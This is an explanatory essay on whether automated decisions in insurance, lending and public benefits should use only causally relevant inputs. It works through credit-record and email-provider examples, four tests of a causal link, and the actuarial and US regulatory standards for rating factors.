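# Should AI Decisions Rest Only on Causally Relevant Reasons?

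## What would it mean to limit AI decisions to causal reasons?

Insurers, lenders, employers and public agencies use automated systems to predict who will crash a car, default on a loan, do well in a job or cheat on a benefit claim. These systems rely on recorded facts that have correlated with such outcomes in the past, and some of those facts have no obvious bearing on the outcome.

A German online furniture shop let customers pay by invoice after it had sent the goods, so each such sale was in effect a small loan. From October 2015 it decided who could pay this way with the help of a credit bureau's score and a "digital footprint", which included the customer's device, email provider, hour of purchase and whether they typed their name without capitals. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) analysed about 250,000 of the shop's purchases in *On the Rise of FinTechs*. Overall, 0.94% of customers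 defaulted, meaning they still had not paid after three reminders. The rate was 1.79% among Android users and 1.07% among users of Apple's iOS. It was 1.96% among customers with a Yahoo address and 0.51% among customers of T-Online, a German internet provider with a well-off clientele. Given one customer who paid and one who defaulted, a model using only the footprint ranked the pair correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the credit bureau's score and 73.6% for the two combined.

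Berg and colleagues think that device and email provider partly stand in for income, which the shop could not easily find out. They cite earlier research in which owning an iOS device was one of the best predictors of a high income. A Yahoo address does not itself stop anyone from paying for a sofa, and if every Yahoo customer were given a T-Online address, presumably the same people would fail to pay.

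The proposal to rule out this kind of reasoning, here called the causal restriction, is that a consequential automated decision may use only inputs that have a causal link to the target, the outcome the system predicts. Under this rule, the shop could ask about income but could not look at the email address.

### How a model learns from past cases

Suppose a lender has records of 100,000 old loans, each listing what the lender knew about the applicant and whether the applicant repaid. A learning method looks for a formula that estimates the probability of default from what the lender knew. It starts with an arbitrary formula, compares the predictions with the actual outcomes, adjusts the weight on each fact to reduce the error, and repeats this until the error stops falling. The developers then test the formula on records they had set aside, to check that it hasn't merely fitted chance patterns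 in the first batch.

A predictive model gives weight to a fact if knowing it reduces the model's error, whether the fact causes the outcome or is only correlated with it. The data may look the same in both cases. The American Academy of Actuaries' *An Actuarial View of Correlation and Causation* (2022) defines causality as a relation in which a change in one thing brings about a change in another, and says that predictive models at best demonstrate association. The standard way to establish a cause is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign a treatment at random and compare the groups afterwards. To learn this way whether email providers affect repayment, the furniture shop would have to assign email providers to customers at random and compare how many in each group paid.

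The Academy borrows an example from the statistics classroom. Across European countries, the number of breeding stork pairs and the number of human births have a correlation of 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match. Large countries have more storks and more babies. The size of the country is a common cause, a third factor that influences two others and so makes them correlate. The stork count is a predictive correlate of births, meaning that it helps to predict them without causing them. It is a good clue for someone who has to guess a country's births and has no other information, but importing storks would not raise the birth rate.

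Researchers draw relations like these as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. In the stork graph, arrows run from country size to storks and to births, but no arrow joins storks and births. In a plausible graph for the furniture shop, arrows likewise run from income to the customer's phone and to repayment, but no arrow joins the phone and repayment.

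When statisticians add country size to a model that predicts births from storks, the number of storks no longer improves the prediction. A correlate like this adds nothing to a model that already includes the common cause, so it is useful only when the common cause can't be observed.

Insurers usually cannot observe what causes losses. To set premiums, they sort customers into groups by expected cost, a practice known as risk classification. They do this with rating factors, which are characteristics of the policyholder or the insured property, such as a driver's age, accident history and model of car. Driving skill would make an excellent rating factor, but testing every customer would cost far too much. As the Casualty Actuarial Society and Insurance Information Institute's *Insurance Rating Variables* (2019) explains, actuaries therefore use age or years of experience as a proxy, a variable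 that stands in for another. A proxy can also stand in for a variable that the insurer is not allowed to use, such as race, and a single proxy can stand in for both an unobservable variable and a prohibited one. Some proxies may fall out of use, because in-car devices that record how a person drives, known as telematics, already let insurers measure some of what they previously had to estimate.

### A worked example: careful drivers and credit records

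In a hypothetical example, half of a car insurer's drivers are careful and half are careless, but the insurer cannot tell which are which. Half of each group drives a high mileage. Each year, 4% of careful low-mileage drivers and 8% of careful high-mileage drivers make a claim. Among careless drivers, the rates are 12% at low mileage and 16% at high mileage. Each claim costs $10,000, so the four groups cost the insurer an average of $400, $800, $1,200 and $1,600 per driver a year.

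The insurer can also look up credit records. The example assumes that people who drive carefully also tend to be careful with bills, though how far this is true of real drivers is disputed. At both mileage levels, 80% of careful drivers and 20% of careless drivers have a good credit record. In the causal graph, arrows run from care to claims, from mileage to claims and from care to the credit record. No arrow runs from the credit record to claims, because removing a driver's debts from the file would not prevent any accidents.

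If premiums cover only claims, and each claim costs $10,000, the insurer can calculate what to charge from the claim rate of each credit group. Among 1,000 low-mileage drivers, 500 are careful and have a 4% claim rate, and 500 are careless and have a 12% claim rate. 400 of the careful drivers and 100 of the careless ones have good credit records. Together they make 28 claims (16 from the careful drivers and 12 from the careless), a rate of 5.6%, so their premium is $560. The 500 drivers with bad records make 52 claims (4 from the 100 careful drivers and 48 from the 400 careless), a rate of 10.4%, so their premium is $1,040. The same calculation for high-mileage drivers gives premiums of $960 with good credit and $1,440 with bad.

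Under the causal restriction, the insurer can still use mileage, since more time on the road means more chances to crash, but it can no longer use credit. All 1,000 low-mileage drivers therefore fall into one group. The 500 careful drivers make 20 claims and the 500 careless ones make 60, for a total of 80, so the claim rate is 8% and the premium is $800. High-mileage drivers pay $1,200.

| Mileage | Credit record | Premium using mileage and credit | Premium using mileage alone | True cost if careful | True cost if careless |
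|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Good | $560 | $800 | $400 | $1,200 |
| High | Good | $960 | $1,200 | $800 | $1,600 |
| Low | Bad | $1,040 | $800 | $400 | $1,200 |
| High | Bad | $1,440 | $1,200 | $800 | $1,600 |

Suppose a careful, low-mileage driver fell ill, missed some payments and now has a bad credit record. This driver costs the insurer $400 a year. The premium is $1,040 with credit in the formula and $800 without it. The restriction saves the driver $240, but they still pay twice what they cost the insurer, because the insurer still doesn't know how carefully they drive.

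The $240 has to come from other drivers, because both price lists raise the same $800,000 from 1,000 low-mileage drivers. Lowering premiums for people with bad credit therefore means raising them for people with good credit. Of the 500 careful drivers, 100 have bad credit and gain from the change. The other 400 cost the insurer just as little, but their premiums rise from $560 to $800. Most of the savings go to careless drivers, who make up 400 of the 500 people with bad credit. Anyone who defends the restriction on behalf of the sick driver also has to defend this transfer.

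Actuarial fairness is the view that a premium is fair when it equals the insured person's expected cost, as estimated from the information used. Both price lists meet this standard, so it does not settle which one is fair. The sick driver belongs to a group that costs an average of $1,040 per person when the estimate uses mileage and credit, and $800 when it uses mileage alone. Neither list involves unfair discrimination as US insurance law defines it, which is a price difference that does not reflect a difference in expected cost.

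If our insurer alone gave up credit records, a rival could offer $560 to low-mileage drivers with good credit, and they would switch. Our insurer would then collect $800 each from customers who cost it $1,040 each. This is adverse selection, the tendency of people who cost more than their premium to buy cover and of people who cost less to leave. A rule that binds every insurer would prevent the rival's offer, though some drivers might still buy less cover. The Casualty Actuarial Society and Insurance Information Institute warn that insurers may also respond to bans on rating factors by turning away customers on whom they expect to lose money.

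### Who has proposed it, and for which decisions

Two American documents have come close to the causal restriction. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021), as introduced, would have let the state's insurance commissioner restrict outside data that had "no direct causal relationship" to losses and also discriminated unfairly against a protected class. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) named evidence of "causal influence" as one way to show that data are relevant. Both are milder than the one-sentence rule above, which bars a non-causal input whether or not it harms a protected group and accepts no substitute for a causal link.

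The rule also needs a limited scope. Few people mind if a music service picks songs using odd correlations, so the rule covers only consequential decisions. Legislators have recently had to define these. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) governs notice, correction of data and human review, but its definition is useful well beyond those duties. Under the bill, a decision is consequential if it bears on a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. Differences in price or other terms also count if they are reasonably likely to limit that access materially. The law applies where a system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, so final human sign-off does not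 by itself exempt a decision.

Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). California's rules on "significant decisions" start on the same day but cover a shorter list of decisions. They leave out insurance and public benefits, as Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* (2026). The hypothetical insurer's premiums would therefore fall within the subject matter of Colorado's law but not of California's rules.

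The furniture shop is a borderline case. Deferred payment is a form of credit, which suggests a lending service, but a customer who was refused it could still pay in advance and get the sofa. Still, the refusal was not trivial. When the shop offered payment by invoice, 85% of customers completed the purchase, compared with 45% when it did not, though Berg and colleagues caution that these figures are only descriptive.

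Colorado's definition leaves a larger gap for investigations because it excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. It may not cover a system that flags benefit claimants for possible fraud, even though a wrong flag can do a person more damage than a high premium. The White House paper covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. A causal restriction would need that wider scope to protect people under suspicion as well as applicants and customers.

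## What counts as a causal link or a "direct relationship"?

A rule that allows only inputs with a causal link to the target needs a definition of "causal link", and there are four main candidates. The direct-cause test requires the input to act on the target without intermediate steps. The any-cause test also accepts inputs that act through intermediate steps. The connection test accepts any causal relation between the two, including a shared cause. The story test requires only a plausible account of why the input and target are correlated.

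All four apply to what an input records, not to the record itself. For example, driving causes accidents, but the odometer reading that records it does not.

### Direct causes

An input passes the direct-cause test if the causal graph has an arrow from it to the target, with no listed variable in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines the arrow to mean that changing the input alone changes the target when all the other variables in the graph are held fixed in at least one setting.

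The encyclopedia illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob controls the flow of gas, and the gas and the igniter produce the flame. If a graph includes only the knob, the igniter and the flame, the knob is a direct cause of the flame. Adding the gas flow to the graph makes the knob an indirect cause, although nothing about the grill has changed.

The same thing can happen to any rating factor. Our hypothetical car insurer had an arrow from mileage to claims, but if someone added the number of times a driver meets other traffic, much of the effect of mileage would run through that. An insurer that wanted to keep a factor would leave the intermediate steps off its list of variables, and an opponent could disqualify almost any factor by adding one. A cause also looks more direct the less anyone knows about how it works, so poorly understood causes pass the test more easily. A regulator could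 use the test only by prescribing the list of variables, and the choice of list would then decide most cases.

### Causes by any route

An input passes the any-cause test if setting it to a different value would change the chance of the target. Statisticians write P(Y | X = x) for the probability of Y among cases in which they observe X = x. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the expression P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y if someone set X to x and left everything else to run as before. In the causal graph, setting X deletes the arrows that point into it, because its usual causes no longer determine its value. X passes the test if P(Y | do(X = x)) differs between at least two values of x.

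The two probabilities can be far apart. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman named Cheryl has an undetected potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of a migraine. On other days each has a 10% chance. Someone who watches Cheryl would see a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and on 12% of the days when she doesn't. But if she decided to eat a banana every day, or never to eat one, she would get a migraine on 26% of days either way, because eating a banana is a sign of the deficiency and doesn't cause migraines.

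Credit records work like the bananas in our insurer's example. Among low-mileage drivers, 10.4% of those with bad credit make a claim, compared with 5.6% of those with good credit. If someone paid off everyone's debts and repaired their records, half of these drivers would still be careless, and 8% would still make a claim. Credit therefore fails the test, whereas mileage passes because switching from low to high mileage would raise a driver's chance of a claim by four percentage points.

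A factor can pass the test and still get too much weight. Suppose that careless people also drove more, so that they made up 80% of high-mileage drivers and 20% of low-mileage ones. The claim rates in the insurer's records would then be 14.4% and 5.6%, a gap of 8.8 points, but only four of those points would come from the driving. An insurer whose model used mileage alone would charge for all 8.8, so a permitted input would bring in most of the non-causal information that the rule was meant to exclude. A strict version of the causal restriction would have to limit the weights as well as the inputs.

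The test also has no minimum effect size. If one email provider's spam filter caught more of the German furniture shop's payment reminders, switching to another provider would make a customer slightly more likely to pay, so the email address would pass the test. Real causes can also fail it. If better brakes shortened stopping distances but tempted people to drive faster, and the two effects cancelled out, fitting better brakes would not change the crash rate.

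### Any causal connection

Under the connection test, an input passes if it causes the target, if the target causes it, or if a third factor causes both. This excludes very little, for a reason the philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out in his 1956 book *The Direction of Time*.

Reichenbach's common cause principle applies when two events, A and B, happen together more often than they would by coincidence, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) states it, either one event causes the other or both have an earlier common cause, C. The common cause must make each event more likely and account for the whole correlation, so that A and B are independent of each other both among cases where C is present and among cases where it is absent.

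Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and leading lady are each ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. The actors eat together, and on 10% of nights the food is tainted. On those nights, each has an 80% chance of falling ill, compared with 10% on other nights. The two illnesses are uncorrelated among the nights with tainted food, and also among the nights without it.

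If the principle is right, every genuine correlation has a causal connection behind it, and an insurer that has found a stable correlation has already passed the connection test. Credit records, email providers and a family history of breast cancer would all pass. The American Academy of Actuaries uses family history as an example of a real but non-causal correlation, since a relative's illness does not give anyone cancer, but some of the genes that contribute to it run in families.

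The test does exclude flukes, which turn up whenever someone searches thousands of variables, and it excludes correlations that come from how the data were selected. Suppose credit had nothing to do with driving, and an insurer accepted only applicants with good credit or a clean driving record. All its customers with bad credit would have clean records, while some of those with good credit would have had crashes. In the insurer's data, bad credit would look like a sign of safe driving. The pattern would disappear once the insurer changed its admission rule.

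Trends over time are a harder case. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so years with high seas tend to be years with expensive bread, yet there is no reason to think the two share a cause. Defenders of Reichenbach reply that successive years are not independent samples, so the pattern is not a correlation in the sense the principle requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply may exclude cases the principle is meant to cover, such as illnesses in a theatre troupe, which also last from one day to the next. Either way, an insurer may find that a correlation between two trends passes an ordinary statistical check even though the trends have no causal connection.

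Good statistical practice already aims to remove flukes and artefacts, so a legislature that adopted the connection test would mostly require insurers to follow that practice.

### A plausible story

US insurance regulators use a version of the story test that they call a rational explanation. The American Academy of Actuaries quotes a definition of this as a plausible narrative that connects a variable to real circumstances or behaviour that contribute to the risk of loss, in terms an educated layperson can readily understand. The explanation doesn't have to strictly prove causality, but it should give enough confidence that the variable is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary". For instance, an insurer that used local murder or theft figures to predict wind damage would need to explain how they are connected.

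This test measures whether people find an explanation believable, not whether the link is causal. Believable explanations are easy to produce after the fact. If people with bad credit make more claims, an insurer can say that people who are careless with bills also drive carelessly. If the data had shown the reverse, it could have said that people with good credit own faster cars and drive in more of a hurry. The regulators ask insurers to explain the direction of the effect as well as its existence, but an insurer that has already seen the data knows which direction to explain.

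The story test and the connection test are both lenient, but the story test is stricter in one respect. A correlation that holds up in every dataset but that nobody can explain passes the connection test but fails the story test, as would a true cause whose mechanism was still unknown.

### The tests applied to hard cases

The table applies the tests to seven facts a car insurer might use to predict claims, and to a symptom a doctor uses to diagnose a disease. The graph used for the direct-cause column includes miles driven, driving habits, skill, alertness and local traffic. Most of the answers are judgements about how crashes happen, and a good trial could show that some of them are wrong.

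| Fact | Direct cause? | Cause by any route? | Any causal connection? | Plausible story? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past at-fault claims | No | Slightly, perhaps in the opposite direction | Yes, through driving habits | Yes |
| Credit record | No | Doubtful | Yes, if the correlation is stable | Yes, though disputed |
| Age | No, acts through skill and alertness | Yes, if a fixed trait can be a cause | Yes | Yes |
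| Sex | No, acts through habits and mileage if at all | Disputed | Yes, if the correlation is stable | Yes |
| Postcode | No, acts through local traffic | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Driver-education certificate | No, acts through skill | Only if the course improves driving | Yes, if the correlation is stable | Yes |
| Symptom of a disease | No | No, the disease causes the symptom | Yes | Yes |

Only miles driven passes the direct-cause test, and it would fail if the graph also listed encounters with other traffic. Every fact in the table can pass the two lenient tests. Only the any-cause test divides the list without depending on which variables someone wrote down, but its answers are also the least certain.

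For example, people who sign up for a driver-education course may already be more cautious than people who don't, in which case their lower claim rate is weak evidence that the teaching works. A randomised trial could settle whether the course reduces claims. The American Academy of Actuaries warns that a causation standard might end the discount for taking such a course. It also thinks causation may be impossible to demonstrate even for driving experience, a well-accepted factor.

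The link between postcode and insurance claims is partly causal. A driver who moves from a village to a city centre meets more traffic and more thieves, which makes a claim more likely. The rest of the difference in claims between the two places reflects differences in who lives there.

Whether credit counts as a cause depends on what is being predicted. Debt might cause a few crashes if worried people drive badly or put off replacing worn tyres. It seems more likely to cause claims, because someone short of money has more reason to claim for a small dent than to pay for the repair. Insurers predict claims, so credit could be a cause of what they predict even if it caused no accidents.

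### Why past claims mostly reveal how someone drives

Few people object when an insurer charges more after an at-fault crash, even though last year's crash does little to cause next year's. If two drivers with the same habits run the same red light a moment apart and only one hits another car, only that driver has a claim on file, but the two are about equally dangerous. The causal graph has arrows from driving habits to both past and future claims, the same shape as the graph for credit records.

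A crash may frighten a driver into taking more care, or the higher premium that follows may lead them to drive less. Either effect would make another crash less likely, so a past claim may cause a driver's risk to fall, even though insurers charge more because past claims are correlated with higher risk.

A past claim raises the estimate of a driver's risk because drivers who have made a claim are more likely to be careless. Our hypothetical insurer's 1,000 low-mileage drivers make 80 claims in the first year, 60 by careless drivers and 20 by careful ones. If nobody's habits change and nobody makes two claims in a year, those 80 drivers make an average of 8 claims in the second year (7.2 from the careless and 0.8 from the careful), a rate of 10%. The other 920 make 72, a rate of 7.8%. In this example, a past claim is a slightly weaker sign of carelessness than bad credit, which goes with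 a claim rate of 10.4%.

Someone who accepts past claims but rejects credit records therefore needs a reason other than causation. Some good candidates are that a past crash is an instance of the conduct the insurer worries about, that the driver was at fault for it, and that it involved driving rather than an unrelated part of life. These reasons concern responsibility and relevance, and none of them makes the past crash a cause of future ones.

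### The difference that time makes

A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash reasons from an effect back to its cause. Machine-learning researchers call an input like the rash an anti-causal feature. Diagnosis works this way because the disease is already present and has had time to produce signs.

A future event has left no traces. Reichenbach pointed out that memories, documents, fossils and tree rings record the past in detail, but nothing comparable records the future. If causes come before their effects, and if his common cause principle holds, a forecast can rest only on causes of the event and on correlates that share a cause with it. For example, a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm, so the barometer's fall is a correlate of the storm, not an early effect of it. Similarly, someone who buys insurance because they expect to make a claim is acting on an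 expectation that exists before the claim does.

The any-cause test thus has different results in forecasting and detection. In forecasting, it removes correlates that share a cause with the target and leaves the causes. In detection, it also removes effects, which are often the best evidence. For example, someone who hides earnings from a benefit office may spend more than their declared income would allow. This spending is an effect of the hidden earnings, so an investigator bound by the test could not consider it. The investigator could still suspect claimants because of their debts and poverty, since these may drive people to cheat, even though the rule is meant to protect claimants.

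So anyone who proposes the any-cause test for investigations and diagnoses has to make an exception for effects of the target. Whether a fact qualifies for the exception depends on what it is used to infer. A rash qualifies when a doctor uses it to diagnose measles, because measles causes the rash. But if a health insurer uses the rash to predict next month's medical bills, it fails the test and the exception doesn't cover it, because the disease causes both the rash and the bills.

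### Can a trait that nobody can change be a cause?

Applying the any-cause test means working out what would happen if someone set the input to a different value. It is hard to say what it would mean to change a person's sex or race in this way.

In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), Holland counted something as a cause only if an experimenter could in theory assign it as a treatment, even if the experiment would be unethical or impractical. According to Greiner's *Causation and Manipulation*, Holland reported that he and a fellow statistician, Donald Rubin, had once made up the motto "no causation without manipulation" for this idea.

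Holland compared three explanations of a woman's good exam result. If she did well because her teacher coached her, we can compare her result with the one she would have had without coaching. Holland thought no such comparison was possible for the claim that she did well because she is a woman, since changing that attribute would leave us with a different person. He thought the claim could only mean that women did better than men on average. The third explanation was that she did well because she studied. Holland was unsure about this one, since an experimenter who forces someone to study has not reproduced the voluntary act. His doubt is awkward for the causal restriction because insurers mostly record what people chose to do, including how far they chose to drive.

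Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejected the motto. For Pearl, a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it, so sex counts as a cause of height and hormone levels. The expression do(X = x) stands for an ideal change that sets X to x and disturbs nothing else, whether or not anyone could carry it out. Pearl was answering the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman, who had argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined because losing weight by diet and losing it by exercise may have different results. Pearl replied that we still say tyre pressure affects how bumpy a ride is, even though we can only alter the pressure by changing the tyre's volume, its temperature or the amount of gas in it.

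Critics also doubted that anyone could test a claim about a change that nobody can make. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, argued that indirect tests are possible. Suppose a diet affects lifespan only by lowering cholesterol, which no one can set directly. In a simple linear model, the diet's effect on lifespan is its effect on cholesterol multiplied by cholesterol's effect on lifespan. If cholesterol has no effect on lifespan, the diet has none either, and a trial of the diet can test that prediction.

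This works well for cholesterol but less well for social traits, where it is unclear what the ideal change would leave the same. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims*, the philosopher James Woodward describes three experiments that the claim "being female causes discrimination in hiring" could refer to. The first changes the applicant's sex but not her qualifications. The second changes only what the employer believes about her sex. The third removes biased practices from law and custom to see whether the gap between men and women disappears. The experiments could have different results, so Woodward treats the three readings as separate causal claims.

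The best-known experiments on hiring change what the employer believes about an applicant's race. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending employers fictitious résumés that were identical except for names suggesting different races. The philosopher Lily Hu objects to reading such studies as if they switched race and held everything else about a person constant. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) summarises her argument that race affects so many of a person's other characteristics that the idea of switching it alone is incoherent.

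Experiments on beliefs can't show an insurer whether a driver's sex affects the risk of a crash. A name on a résumé can change what an employer does, but an insurer's belief about a driver's sex does not make the driver crash. The causal restriction concerns the effect of the trait itself on the outcome, and Holland and Hu find this kind of causal claim the most doubtful.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "intervention". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* distinguishes two senses. In the looser sense, an intervention only has to set a variable in an equation to a new value. If an equation assigns warm blood to kittens and cold blood to lizards, then being a kitten counts as a cause of warm blood. The stricter sense also requires a coherent idea of changing the thing itself, and nobody has a coherent idea of turning a kitten into a lizard. *Causal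 agnosticism about race* takes a middle position, arguing that race often violates conditions that causal inference depends on, so researchers should be more modest about its causal role.

Supporters of the causal restriction may not expect this choice to affect whether insurers can use sex. On Holland's view, sex can never pass the any-cause test, so the restriction would bar it. On Pearl's view, sex passes if it affects how people drive at all, and insurers could then use it unless another law forbade it. A rule that required causes without addressing fixed traits would leave courts to settle a dispute that has divided statisticians since the 1980s. It would be more sensible to deal with protected traits separately, and to ask insurers to replace fixed traits with the factors through which they are supposed to affect driving. For age, those might be experience, eyesight and reaction time.

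### A cause in the population and a cause in one person's case

Even a well-established cause may not operate in a particular person. A driver who covers long distances on empty motorways might say that mileage adds very little to their risk, and might be right. Nobody can check, because the same person can't drive both a high and a low mileage in the same year. Holland called this inability to observe one person under both treatments the fundamental problem of causal inference. A trial compares groups instead, so it measures an average effect.

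An average effect can hide opposite effects in different groups. If a driving course made novices safer but made experienced drivers overconfident, its average effect across all drivers could be zero. The certificate would then fail the any-cause test for the whole population but pass it for novices, so the rule would have to specify which population counts.

The gap remains even after the outcome is known. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man called Ted develops lung cancer after working with asbestos and sues his employer. He has to show that he would probably have stayed well without the asbestos. Among people like Ted, 11% of those exposed to asbestos get lung cancer, compared with 6% of those not exposed. Perhaps 6% get the disease regardless and another 5% get it only if exposed. In that case, the chance that asbestos made the difference for Ted is 5 in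 11, or 45%. But perhaps 11% get it only if exposed and a different 6% get it only if *not* exposed, in which case the chance is 100%. Both possibilities fit the figures. The court requires a chance above 50%, and the statistics alone can't establish whether Ted's case meets that threshold.

If a causal restriction required a cause in each person's own case, it would ban every statistical input, including mileage. It has to mean a cause across some population. The restriction therefore wouldn't get people judged as individuals, because an insurer that used only causal factors would still charge each driver the average for a group.

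### Which test fits the phrase "direct relationship"?

"Direct relationship" is not a technical term. Colorado's 2021 insurance bill originally included a requirement of a "direct causal relationship", which legislators dropped before the bill became law. Read literally, that phrase describes the direct-cause test. Under that test, smoking stops being a direct cause of lung cancer once someone adds tar in the lungs to the causal graph, and no legislature is likely to want a rule that works this way.

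The any-cause test is the better reading. It takes "direct" to rule out a relationship that exists only because a third factor causes both facts, however many steps lie between cause and effect. This fits the usual complaint about email addresses and credit records, that they are related to the outcome only because of something else.

For a car insurer, the any-cause test would allow miles driven and at least part of the effect of postcode. It would ban credit records unless someone showed that debt itself leads to claims, and it would end the discount for driver education unless the course worked. It would also ban past claims, except for any small effect a crash has on later driving. That would probably surprise most people who ask for a "direct relationship", because a record of crashes is their standard example of a fair factor. To keep it, they would have to add an exception for past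 instances of the conduct being predicted. The exception would be easy to write for crashes, and a lender would rely on it to keep using missed payments, which are also mostly a sign of what a borrower is like and how much money they have.

The other choices would change much more or much less. The direct-cause test would ban all eight facts in the table if the graph were detailed enough. The connection test would ban none of them as long as the correlations were stable, so the furniture shop could keep using email addresses. The story test would also allow this if the shop explained that customers of some email providers tend to have more money.

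## What must insurers show about the factors they use?

US states regulate insurance prices, and most require by law that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. A rate is excessive if it is unreasonably high for the cover it buys, and inadequate if it is too low to pay the expected claims. Unfair discrimination again means price differences that do not reflect differences in expected cost. An insurer can meet all three requirements without knowing why one group of customers costs more than another.

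### Why correlation has been enough

The standard requires differences in price to reflect differences in cost. Our hypothetical car insurer charges low-mileage drivers $480 more if they have bad credit. To defend that gap, its actuary has to show that these drivers cost about $480 more in claims, and the insurer's records show that they do. The records would look the same whether debt made people crash or careless people tended to fall into debt, so proving which explanation is right would not change the comparison.

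Oddly, this sense of "unfair" can apply to limits on premium increases. In a sample filing in *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a white paper by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a new pricing model raises the premium on a Las Vegas policy from $550 to $715. The model adds 12% for the age of a 25-year-old man on the policy, 10% for the deductible, 4% for the district and about 1.5% for one of the cars, with each increase applied on top of the last. The insurer limits the total rise to 15%, so the customer pays $632.50. Elsewhere in the paper, the commissioners warn that some states may view measures that soften increases as unfairly discriminatory if they substantially weaken the connection between premiums and costs.

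Legislatures also ban particular factors, however well they predict cost. The commissioners give education and occupation as examples of factors that a state's law might not allow. But these bans cover only the factors they name, and any other factor generally needs only to correlate with cost.

### The actuaries' own standard

Actuaries who sort customers into price groups follow a professional standard, ASOP No. 12, and must disclose any material departure from it. The current version is the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005), which replaced a 1989 text. Under this standard, actuaries should choose characteristics that are related to the expected outcome. They can demonstrate the relationship by showing that actual or reasonably anticipated costs correlate with the characteristic. Under a separate paragraph on causality, they don't have to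 establish cause and effect. Rates count as "equitable", or fair, if the differences between them reflect material differences in expected cost.

The Board's background notes give a historical reason for tying prices to cost. In the nineteenth century, assessment societies sold life insurance at rates that did not vary with age, and they failed. Older people had far more reason to join on those terms than young people did. A society could have avoided this problem by basing its prices on death rates by age, without any theory of why people age.

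The 2005 standard also allows an actuary to rely on an explanation without data. For example, an actuary might not need to demonstrate that people with seriously impaired, uncorrected vision are worse risks as drivers. Either a correlation or an obvious explanation can therefore justify a factor without the other.

A draft revision of the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* would require more explanation from actuaries than the current standard and, at least on paper, less support from data. The Board approved the draft in September 2023 and took comments until May 2024. Under the draft, an actuary should have a "rational explanation" that the relationship between a characteristic and the risk is not obscure, irrelevant or arbitrary. The actuary still does not have to demonstrate a causal relationship. The draft also removes the sentence that made correlation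 the way to demonstrate a relationship, and it lets actuaries rely on professional judgement when they lack clear evidence.

Amy Angell objected to that trade at length on behalf of the American Academy of Actuaries' Casualty Practice Council. The council accepted that the phrase has intuitive appeal but called it subjective in practice. People tend to favour explanations that come easily to mind or confirm what they already believe, and the council thought actuaries should justify factors mainly by anticipated claims, "not with rhetoric or personal opinions". It also thought that proving a negative, such as that a relationship is *not* arbitrary, would be onerous. It asked the Board to restore the correlation test and to use the word "plausible" rather than "rational".

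The change of word matters because the council considers a relationship plausible if common sense supports it or if there is some basic evidence for it, such as a historical correlation. A factor could then count as plausible simply because it had predicted claims in the past, so requiring insurers to explain it would add almost nothing to requiring them to measure it.

| Version of ASOP No. 12 | Does the actuary need a correlation? | Does the actuary need an explanation? | Does the actuary need proof of cause? |
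|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 standard | Usually, though obvious links can do without one | No | No |
| 2023 draft | Not expressly | Yes, a "rational" one | No |
| Casualty council's proposal | Usually | Only where evidence is lacking, and then a "plausible" one | No |

The Actuarial Standards Board has not adopted the draft. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), a task force was still working on the revision that year, and in mid-2026 the draft remained on the Board's *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* list. An actuary can still rely on the 2005 sentence about cause and effect.

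### What the commissioners mean by a rational explanation

The phrase came from the regulators. State insurance commissioners coordinate their work through the NAIC. One of its task forces adopted the white paper in September 2020, and the full association did so in April 2021. The paper lists things for state officials to look for when an insurer files a price list based on a predictive model. It concentrates on car and home insurance and on generalised linear models, the standard type in both, which estimate the effect of each factor while allowing for the others.

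A rational explanation is a plausible narrative that a layperson can follow, linking a variable to the risk of loss. It must do more than restate the correlation. Reviewers may find possible causes relevant, but the commissioners add that "proving causation is neither practical nor expected".

They wanted the explanation for two reasons. First, a regulator who has approved a factor may have to defend it to a consumer, legislator or journalist, and "the model found it" is a poor defence. Second, the explanation can reduce the risk that a correlation is spurious, temporary or confined to one dataset.

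That second use addresses a weakness in statistical evidence. Insurers often report a p-value, which is the probability of finding a correlation at least as strong as the one in the data if the variable had no real connection to losses. The commissioners give the example of a variable with a p-value of 0.001, which is strong evidence if the insurer tested only that variable. If it tested 1,000 similar variables and picked the best, the evidence is far weaker, because one useless variable in every 1,000 should do that well by luck. A sensible account of how the variable relates to losses gives a reviewer some reason to think the correlation is not due to luck. A list of the variables that the insurer tried and dropped would be more direct evidence. Reviewers can ask for one, but the white paper ranks it among the most detailed items, which they typically request only if they have serious concerns.

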